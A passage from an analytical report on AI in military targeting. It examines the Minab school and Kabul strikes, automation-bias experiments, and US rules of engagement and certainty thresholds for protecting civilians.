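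Just Security's analysis, based on the preliminary inquiry, had considered a different crime, intentionally attacking civilian objects, and doubted that a prosecutor could prove it if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It considered a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. It was much firmer on the duty to verify targets, finding it hard to see how anyone had done everything feasible when commercial images showed that the building had changed use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. CNN's later account of bypassed warnings strengthens the case for recklessness, but the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and there is no public evidence that anyone told the commanders they were about to hit a school.

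### Would a slower review have saved the school?

Extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at new evidence. Albergotti says people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared recent images with older ones. Earlier reviews of the same building had left the entry unchanged, and another officer reading that entry would probably have approved it too.

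To act on the age warnings, however, an officer would have had to seek out current imagery or other sources. The changes were easy to see, and military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. Such a review would therefore very probably have prevented the strike.

There was time to check the intelligence behind the target, because the building could not move and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. American doctrine includes such a check, called target vetting, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

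A careful review also needs trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

### Would software have caught it?

Change-detection software compares two images of the same place. It lines them up so that each point on the ground falls on the same pixel, corrects for differences in light and season, and marks the areas that still differ by more than a set threshold. At Minab it could have marked the new wall, the entrances and the sports field.

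The American military had such software but, according to Albergotti, used it only after a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly. The military therefore did not run it on sites where reviewers had noticed nothing, even though it was the tool best suited to finding overlooked changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

Even an automatic comparison could have missed the site's conversion to a school if it had started from too recent an image. The school was already there in 2019, and the main visible change at the complex between then and 2026 was a set of walls that, according to the Washington Post's analysis, separated a clinic from the other buildings in 2022. To detect the conversion, the software would have needed an image from before the fence went up, ideally from the date when an analyst assigned the military label. A person would still have had to work out that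 the changed site had become a school.

Searching public information would have been simpler. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, Albergotti notes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for people to check. The program would only have to measure the distance from each target to the nearest listed school, clinic or place of worship. Linking the database to the tool that held the 2019 note could also have revealed the warning, without any AI.

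False alarms matter much less in this kind of check than in a system that nominates targets, because they take up an analyst's time, whereas a wrong nomination can kill a family. In the imaginary list of 1,000 targets, 96 of which have become civilian sites, a check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 86 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Although just under half of the alarms are right, 22 analysts could examine all 176 flagged sites in one eight-hour day, at an hour per site, whereas the full list would take 125 analysts. The remaining danger is to the ten civilian sites that the check misses, especially if officers treat an unflagged target as safe to strike.

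Either kind of software could probably have drawn attention to the school. But according to CNN's sources, the commanders bypassed the warnings they already had, and they might have bypassed another alert too. A stronger design would keep an old entry off the strike list until an officer had examined a recent image and recorded the result.

### The argument that AI could protect civilians

Larry Lewis, an American researcher on civilian casualties, and others argue that militaries should use AI to check targets against schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and to warn crews when civilians come near a target. Neither use requires software to decide who is an insurgent, the task that camera footage and phone records support least well.

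There is good evidence that better identification would reduce harm to civilians. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The same experts found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of the missions succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that a force must choose between sparing civilians and succeeding, though it does not prove that sparing civilians caused the success, because better-trained units might do both well. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan that included using AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians, but it has since abandoned much of that work.

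There is much less evidence that AI can deliver the improvement. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Developers of those cars can count crashes per mile, but no military publishes how many targets it misidentifies per thousand strikes. The shepherd whom Maven detected in a recorded video is a single example, and the figures from Somalia show no clear benefit. Neither Crootof nor Albergotti cites a trial of a protected-site check.

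The Pentagon could test the software without firing a weapon. Analysts could take an old target list that contained errors discovered later, give the software only the information available at the time, and count how many errors it caught and how many correct entries it flagged. They would need to include errors that no journalist or investigator had exposed, because a school with painted walls and a website is unusually easy to identify.

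Warning that people are present is harder than checking buildings. The pupils at Minab were in class, under a roof, so a detector working on overhead video could not have picked them up. Detectors also miss people who move or look different from those in the training images. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency in which eight Marines evaded a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, others hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Civilians who crouch behind a wall or shelter under a sheet during an attack might also go undetected.

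An enemy could also exploit protective software by storing weapons in a listed school. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes, so an alarm should send the case to a person for review but need not permanently rule out an attack.

In an insurgency, there are fewer public records to check targets against. A clinic in a rented room or a religious class in a farmhouse may not be on any map, and satellite images will show an ordinary house. The wedding guests at Bounti were sitting under trees, at a spot that no list of protected sites would have included.

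## Human review: how well people catch a machine's mistakes

With most of the systems described so far, a person formally decides whether to attack, and armed forces present that person as the safeguard against a wrong label. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same remarks, broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, he praised AI tools that cut work from hours to seconds. Human decisions protect civilians only if the people making them notice wrong labels, and they often miss such errors even when no software has advised them.

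### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, the day before the last American evacuation flights from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a parked car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Commanders expected another attack from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State.

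General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours beforehand, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The strike team followed the car for eight hours and interpreted what it saw to fit the attack it expected.

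| What the team saw | How the team read it | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | The wrong car, of a very common model |
| A bag | A threat | A laptop bag |
| Men unloading bags and jugs at another compound | A match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The compound housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid group |
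| Men loading the boot | Explosives | Nothing that endangered American forces |
| A large fireball after the strike | A second explosion, from the car's contents | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

The detail about the laptop bag comes from the journalist Azmat Khan. In an NPR interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022), she said she had seen the same errors "over and over" in other strikes. The Air Force's inspector general interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law. The Department of Defense's one-page summary of his findings, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief.

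The team watched eight hours of video and did not correct the mistake, because most of what they saw was almost as likely from an innocent driver as from a bomber. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that the car belonged to a bomber. If a bomber would load heavy items on 90% of days and an aid worker on 60%, seeing the men load the boot should have raised the probability only to 60%. But if the team asked only whether the loading was consistent with a bomb, they would have seen it as strong confirmation.

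Video from two minutes before the launch also showed a child in the compound, but nobody on the team noticed at the time, CBS News reported.

### How often people misidentify civilians

CNA (2018), an American research centre that analyses military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, which matches the study that Crootof cited. In one of its examples, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province in May 2011 had come under attack every day for a week. They saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four other people aged 6 to 17.

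CNA's figure is a share of casualties and can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many identifications the same forces got right. It does show that many casualties came from misidentification, not just from stray bombs or unseen bystanders.

The military's files on the air war in Iraq and Syria suggest a different pattern. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, examined 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. In more than half of those, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was fired. This is a failure to foresee bystanders, and the target may still have been correct.

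But the files probably understate misidentification, because an attacker who has mistaken civilians for fighters tends to record them as fighters. In 2016, American forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where villagers were sheltering, and that more than 120 of the villagers had died. In other cases, the military mistook rescuers rushing to a bombed building for fighters, and wrongly took men riding motorcycles "in formation" as a sign of an imminent attack.

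Software can improve on human judgement without being perfect. If people and software made different mistakes, each could catch some of the other's. Experiments have tested whether people catch software's mistakes.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can lead people to follow a system even when other information contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol meaning "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

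A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not they were right, and they never learned which answers were correct.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online in the United States |
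| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Following the robot reduced accuracy because most first answers were right. If a participant is right 72% of the time and a robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in 72% of the disagreements. Participants were more likely to keep a correct answer than an incorrect one, but they still changed so many correct answers that their final answers in the second study were less accurate than coin tosses.

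The robot's manner made little difference. In the second study, some participants worked with a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box, as targeting software might, and they still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when it disagreed. When the robot agreed with them, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

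People were less ready to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold back. That resistance would protect some civilians if an officer judged them to be civilians before the software disagreed. But an officer who reviews a list of nominated targets usually sees the label "insurgent" before forming his own judgement.

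The experiment tested memory for symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it did not resemble any real military procedure. None of the participants was recruited as a soldier, and no lives depended on their answers. The results are good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine even when told it is fallible, but they don't show how often a trained officer would do so.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

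*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a more realistic task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

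Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. That includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to switch, so the rate is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in Holbrook and colleagues' studies. If the advice matched the first answer half the time and nobody switched in those rounds, participants switched in about 46% of disagreements. Some of those switches corrected a mistake, so the figure measures reliance on advice, which is not always a bias.

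People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. With other characteristics held constant, their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

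People who were better at the task also relied less on the advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time on an algorithm's advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong. Participants also switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", although the advice was no better. A claimed accuracy figure could likewise lead an officer to trust a system more than is warranted, particularly if the developers measured it in another country or at a different threshold.

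Participants also deferred to human advisers. When the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, participants switched their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm, so replacing the software with a confident colleague would not remove this deference.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of a decision aid. Participants preferred their own answers, even though the aid was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a forecasting mistake than they did in a human who made the same mistake.

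Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe both experiments and point out that they forced people to accept or reject the advice outright. They instead asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight a person gives to the advice is

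weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the machine, and 1 means they adopted its answer. Averaging best explained most people's behaviour, and many did not give the machine's estimate less weight when it was far from their own.

Averaging one's own estimate with a machine's could be dangerous in targeting, though it often works well for judging proportions of colour. Suppose an officer reads the intelligence on a man and thinks there is a 30% chance that he is an insurgent. The officer then sees that the software has scored the man 90 out of 100. If the officer treats the score as a probability and averages the two, the estimate doubles to 60%. But the score may be based on the same phone records the officer has just read, in which case it should have changed the estimate very little.

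### Evidence from soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. It compares US Military Academy cadets with members of the public of similar age and education on a hypothetical target identification task, in which participants get help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Cadets are closer than psychology students to the people who will review targets, but few have chosen a target in a war.

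An accident in Iraq shows that trained operators can also fail to check a machine. On 2 April 2003, the software of a Patriot air defence system misclassified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. According to CNA, an early-warning aircraft had already identified the jet as friendly. The Patriot's operator was not following that information and did not examine the track before ordering the launchers into operating mode. The system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn count two Patriot accidents that year, which killed three people in all.

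In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) considers excessive trust in the machine a probable cause of the Patriot accidents. The human operator had a legal duty and access to contradictory evidence, but lacked the time or the habit of looking at it. A reviewer of suspected insurgents faces a harder task, because there is no equivalent of an early-warning aircraft to identify civilians.

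### What a reviewer adds to a list of 18,900 names

In the imaginary region of a million adults, the software flagged 9,000 insurgents and 9,900 civilians, for a precision of 48%. Suppose reviewers check every name, and reject half of the civilians and a tenth of the insurgents. They leave 8,100 insurgents and 4,950 civilians:

precision = 8,100 / (8,100 + 4,950) ≈ 62%

The review spared 4,950 civilians and wrongly cleared 900 insurgents, a substantial improvement overall. But 38% of the people who passed both the software and the human check are still civilians. To raise precision to 90% while keeping the same 8,100 insurgents, the reviewers would have to reject 91% of the civilians the software flagged.

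Review raises precision only if reviewers are more likely to reject a civilian than an insurgent, which requires evidence that distinguishes the two. If they rejected 30% of the names on the list at random, 6,300 insurgents and 6,930 civilians would remain, and precision would still be 48%.

The phone records used to produce the list are poorly suited to this, because the 9,900 civilians are on it for resembling insurgents in those same records. Suppose that 6,000 of them have records no expert could tell from an insurgent's. Even a reviewer who rejected the other 3,900 and kept every insurgent would reach a precision of only 60%. To do better, the reviewer would need information the software did not use, such as word from a trustworthy local source that a man on the list drives a lorry for a living.

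People can catch many of a machine's mistakes when they can see the evidence themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Half of the students also saw an AI's recommendation, which was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten images of one type. The wrong advice roughly tripled mistakes on those ten images, from an average of 0.69 among students without the AI to 2.21 among students with it, but the students who saw it still overruled it 78% of the time.

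They could do so because the tissue was on the screen and a simple rule gave the right answer. A table of phone calls offers no comparable rule for telling a courier from a lorry driver. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistakes after it stopped advising them. Officers who spend months with a system that flags civil defence workers as insurgents may learn to see them that way too, and switching off the software would not immediately restore the officers' independent judgement.

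### Time, evidence, authority and feedback

Effective review takes time, and the reviewer has to use that time to look for other explanations. Before the Kabul strike, the military followed a car for eight hours without finding out that its driver worked for an aid group. McKenzie said it was "not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to establish the pattern of life, meaning what people at a place normally do. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the inspector general also concluded that the compressed timeline had made careful analysis difficult.

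People also rely more on advice under pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers at an algorithm's suggestion about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and made the aircraft harder to see. If software nominates ten times as many targets, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each unless the force hires more of them. One Israeli officer described reviews of 20 seconds per name, which is too short to check much beyond what the screen shows.

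Reviewers also need access to the original intelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that Israeli software had mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" and that people were added to a target list as a result. Someone caught the mistake, but a reviewer who saw only the English text, or only a score calculated from it, would have had no reason to doubt the translation.

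Evidence can also be lost when people pass it on. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. CNA recounts that analysts watching the video reported children to the drone's crew, but the ground forces who decided to attack never heard about them. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

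The pilots in Uruzgan had the authority to stop, and they used it once they had evidence of a mistake. Reviewers of a target list need the same authority before anyone fires. They must be able to reject a name without proving that the person is a civilian or harming their own careers. If commanders reward officers for the number of targets they approve, formal permission to refuse will do little. A force could check for this problem by counting how often reviewers refuse. A refusal rate near zero would mean that either the software was almost perfect or nobody was really reviewing its output.

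Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' studies never did, and they kept following random advice. The American military has often given its own people little feedback either. In the files Khan examined, the military had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases and had rarely recorded lessons. Larry Lewis, who researches civilian casualties, analysed such files for a Pentagon study in 2018, but almost all his findings were missing from the final report. Feedback also has to include the machine's successes, because people who hear only about its failures may start to reject good advice.

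### Can better design fix review?

Some of these failures may have remedies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that make people think before they accept advice. An officer might have to deliberate before seeing the software's recommendation, or receive it only on request. Such procedures reduced over-reliance in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues where people planned healthy meals.

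Forming a judgement first is not enough on its own. In both studies by Holbrook and colleagues, participants had as much time as they wanted to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, yet they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. They had only a fading memory to rely on. The procedure is more likely to work if the officer must first write down evidence for and against the label, then justify any change of mind with something other than the score.

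Training may help if it goes well beyond the basics. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who did poorly during practice, those with the most AI knowledge and experience were nearly 70% accurate in using advice, compared with about 50% for those with the least. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that training would produce the same gain.

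After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions and a review of how crews check for civilians. Just Security's article calls these solutions "fairly modest" and notes that he limited them to strikes in self-defence against imminent threats. A stronger safeguard would be to show the video to an analyst who did not know about the expected attack and ask what the men were doing. In Kabul, such an analyst might have described people moving bags and containers between offices.

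The best evidence from a real war concerns changes made well before the decision to fire. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan gave more weight to the risk to civilians when planning operations. It put snipers in place beforehand to reduce the need for artillery and bombs, and used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like in an area. CNA reports that the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or to the safety of its own troops. CNA attributes much of this to soldiers having to make fewer judgements in the heat of the moment.

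This suggests that good design can make human judgement safer, but the force changed its training and orders at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each measure contributed. The force also had troops on the ground who could learn local routines. Central Command had almost none of these advantages in Kabul, and a force that screens a population by phone from another country would have even fewer.

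Armed forces could measure the quality of review by adding test cases to a reviewer's queue, such as the records of aid workers or drivers whose identity they had confirmed, and counting how many the reviewer rejected. They would also need to include confirmed insurgents, because a reviewer who rejected everyone would get a perfect score on the civilians. A separate team would have to keep every test case off the real strike list. The results would show what shares of civilians and insurgents reviewers reject, which are the two numbers used in the calculation above. No military has published these numbers for any of the systems described here.

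## Rules of engagement: how certain a force must be before it fires

Even with good reviewers, a force has to decide how much doubt should stop an attack. The law of war sets a minimum level of certainty, and rules of engagement usually require more. The United States is the easiest case to study because it has released several versions of its strike rules, though with passages blacked out.

### Status, conduct and positive identification

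American troops may fire at someone because of status or conduct. Once a senior authority has declared a group hostile, troops may attack its members whatever those members are doing. Troops may also fire at anyone who commits a hostile act, such as shooting at a patrol, or who shows hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, such as aiming a rifle at a patrol.

Troops need positive identification before firing under either a status rule or a conduct rule. A rules card for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". They don't have to know who the person is. Under a status rule, they must be reasonably certain that the person is a member of a hostile group. No camera can show membership, so software that scores affiliation has the most influence under this kind of rule. Under a conduct rule, troops can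 see the act but may misread it, as soldiers in Kunar did when they mistook girls cutting grass for attackers.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that American commands still needed common standards for positive identification (DoD OIG, 2026). Most of the commands had not carried out strikes recently and had to write much of their own guidance.

### The 2009 limits on air strikes in Afghanistan

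In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes and artillery fire on homes. Troops under fire from a house were to pull back if they could do so safely, because the gunmen inside might have a family with them. They could still call in a strike in self-defence if they had no other option. McChrystal argued that a force could lose the war by turning the population against it, even if it won such fights.

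By the UN's count, international and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops roughly doubled over that time. CNA saw no apparent harm to missions or troops from the force's wider changes.

Many soldiers disagreed with the new rules. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal, and headquarters refused repeated requests for artillery. Five Americans died. Some survivors blamed the rules, while Army investigators put much of the blame on negligent leadership at battalion headquarters. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the limits but barred junior commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. His order suggests some officers had been applying the rules more strictly than McChrystal intended.

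American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to almost 500 in 2010. Over the same period, American troop numbers roughly tripled, many of the new units went to the most violent districts, and roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths. The rise therefore doesn't show that the limits led to more deaths, though they may have led to deaths in particular firefights.

### "Near certainty", from 2013 to 2022

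The United States adopted a stricter standard outside "areas of active hostilities", its label for places such as Afghanistan where it was openly fighting. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required near certainty that a named terrorist had been correctly identified and was present, and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, as PBS reported when the government published the document in 2016.

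The condition about non-combatants covers a farmer mistaken for a fighter as well as bystanders, because the White House defined a non-combatant as anyone whom the law of war forbids a force to attack. This makes it very hard to approve strikes on groups. If a force is 95% sure that each of ten men is a fighter, and its possible mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are fighters is only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The French thought they were watching about 40 men at Bounti. Even if they had been 99% sure of each man, the same calculation gives a one-in-three chance that at least one was a civilian. In practice the mistakes are seldom independent, and at Bounti the French made one wrong inference about almost everyone present.

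President Trump replaced these rules in 2017 with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, and President Biden tightened them again in 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules applied | Outside areas of active hostilities | Counterterrorism strikes anywhere abroad | Outside areas of active hostilities |
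| Certainty about the target | Near certainty of identity and presence | Blacked out | Near certainty of membership in an approved group; other wording blacked out |
| Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Who had to pose a threat | The target | The target's group | The named target |
| President's role | Approved each operational plan | Decided certain cases, such as adding a new group | Approved each country plan and each name |

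Under the 2017 rules, agencies could attack ordinary members of a group without showing that each one was a threat, and they no longer had to separate named leaders from other targets in their proposals. The main question became whether a person belonged to the group, which is the hardest thing to establish. The written protection for civilians did not change. The standard for the target's presence was lowered, but that need not endanger civilians, since a strike on a remote camp might miss the commander and kill only his fighters.

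The rules also allowed exceptions country by country. The New York Times reported in 2021 that these exceptions often kept the "near certainty" standard for women and children but accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men. Men are the people a force is most likely to mistake for insurgents, and everyone killed at Bounti was a man.

A president could avoid the 2013 standard by designating a place an area of active hostilities. Trump reportedly did this with parts of Somalia in March 2017, which is one reason the Somalia figures cannot show Maven's effect alone. The 2022 memorandum left that power with the president and also let forces act outside its rules to defend themselves or foreign partners from an imminent attack. The Kabul strike of 2021 was a self-defence strike, so the strictest rules may not cover the most hurried decisions, in which mistakes are likely.

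Two other 2022 provisions are relevant to scoring software. A strike on anyone other than an approved, named person required a special variance from the president, so a high score alone would not have been enough to strike an unidentified phone user. Agencies also had to report the number and identities of the people they had killed, in a preliminary report within 48 hours and a formal one within seven days. If the agencies reported honestly, they could not record an unknown man as a militant just because they had killed him.

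### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has published no comparable text. Citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration allowed lower-level officials to authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Lowering the level of approval doesn't necessarily lower the certainty required, but it usually means fewer people examine the evidence.

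Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be no more "overbearing rules of engagement", according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). On 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the Minab school, he promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in Iran, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Neither remark shows how certain an officer had to be before attacking a target in Yemen or Iran.

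### From words to a threshold

A classifier needs a number where the rules have a phrase. One way to get it is to ask how much worse it is to kill a civilian by mistake than to spare an insurgent. Call the answer *k*, and let *p* be the probability that a particular person is an insurgent. Firing carries an expected cost of *k*(1−*p*), and holding fire an expected cost of *p*. Firing is the better choice only if

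p > k/(k+1)

The threshold is 50% when *k* = 1, 90% when *k* = 9, and 99% when *k* = 99. The formula also works in reverse, giving the value of *k* that a force's practice implies. In the invented breakdown of Lavender's list, 60% of the people added by lowering the threshold were fighters. A force that attacked them all would be treating a civilian's death as only 1.5 times as bad as sparing a fighter, before counting anyone else in the house. This would not be visible in the average for the whole list, so the threshold has to apply to each person.

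Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives American intelligence analysts a scale on which "nearly certain" means 95 to 99%. If the strike rules meant the same by "near certainty", they would imply a *k* of between 19 and 99, but their public text does not adopt the scale. The Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across operations and intelligence. Until the terms match, an analyst and a commander can use the same word for different levels of certainty. DoD OIG judged that the Joint Staff's steps might not meet the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disagreed.

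The value of *k* also depends on the situation. Sparing a man who is about to detonate a bomb is far worse than sparing one who is asleep, so *k* is smaller in self-defence and a lower probability can justify firing. If the force can wait, the threshold rises. Suppose *k* is 9, and another hour of watching would establish who the man is but with a 20% risk of losing him. The expected harm from waiting is 0.2*p*, and firing at once does less expected harm only if *p* is above about 98%.

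### Why a score is rarely that probability

The formula requires a true probability, but most scores only rank people by how likely they are to be insurgents. Even a score that developers have checked against known outcomes becomes inaccurate if the force moves to a district with far fewer insurgents.

Where insurgents are rare, a force needs very strong evidence before it fires. If 1% of people are insurgents, a pattern of behaviour must be 891 times as common among insurgents as among civilians to justify a 90% probability that someone who shows it is an insurgent, and 9,801 times as common to justify 99%. At the strictest setting in the imaginary region of a million adults, insurgents were 600 times as likely as civilians to be flagged, which gave a precision of 86%, below the 90% required even for *k* = 9.

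Even an accurate probability may not show whether a force can lawfully attack a person, which the force must determine under the rules. If the software learned to find associates of a group, 95% is only the probability that the person is an associate.

The poor scores are only one reason many military lawyers resist any fixed number. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available, which depends on the urgency and on how much harm a mistake would do. A strike also tends to rest on a few unusual pieces of intelligence, with no record of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. And an officer told that 90% is enough may stop asking about the other 10%, as did the Israeli officer who said that "statistically it's fine".

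Nobody can check whether a force kept to "near certainty" if the force never defines the term. A numerical threshold is probably more useful for testing software than for authorising attacks. A force could test a system on confirmed cases from the same region and refuse to use it if the share of insurgents among the people it flagged fell below a set minimum. Officers would still have to judge each attack on its own evidence.

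The 2023 revision of the Law of War Manual follows the lawyers' approach and gives no percentage for overcoming its presumption that people are protected. Its advantage over the presidential rules is that it states a legal duty that applies in every war, whereas near certainty was a policy for certain places that a president could waive. The manual leaves open whether a score counts as information about the person.

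### Estimates of civilian deaths and their cut-off values

Before a planned strike, staff usually estimate how many civilians it will kill. They mark the area the weapon will damage, identify the buildings inside it, and estimate how many people will be in them at the time of the strike. If the expected number of deaths is above a cut-off value, the decision goes to a higher commander. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill about 30 or more civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. For strikes in Gaza, officers described limits of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths when the target was a junior fighter.

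These estimates leave out mistaken identity, because staff count the intended targets as fighters. Suppose that a strike will kill four men in a car on an empty road, and that each is 80% likely to be an insurgent. The official estimate is zero civilian deaths, so the strike passes even the strictest cut-off. The true expected number is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. A more honest estimate would add each target's chance of being a civilian to the count of bystanders:

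expected civilian deaths = expected bystander deaths + sum of (1 − p) over the targets

If a force used this sum, becoming more certain about its targets would lower the estimate, just as choosing a smaller bomb would.

The American military uses a different standard of proof after a strike. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes guidance under which assessors decide whether civilian harm was "more likely than not". ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since 2025.) If ten of the dead each have a 40% chance of having been civilians, the expected number of civilians is four, but assessors who judge each death separately will record none. A force can therefore repeatedly breach the "near certainty" standard without its records showing it.

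### The civilian-harm plan

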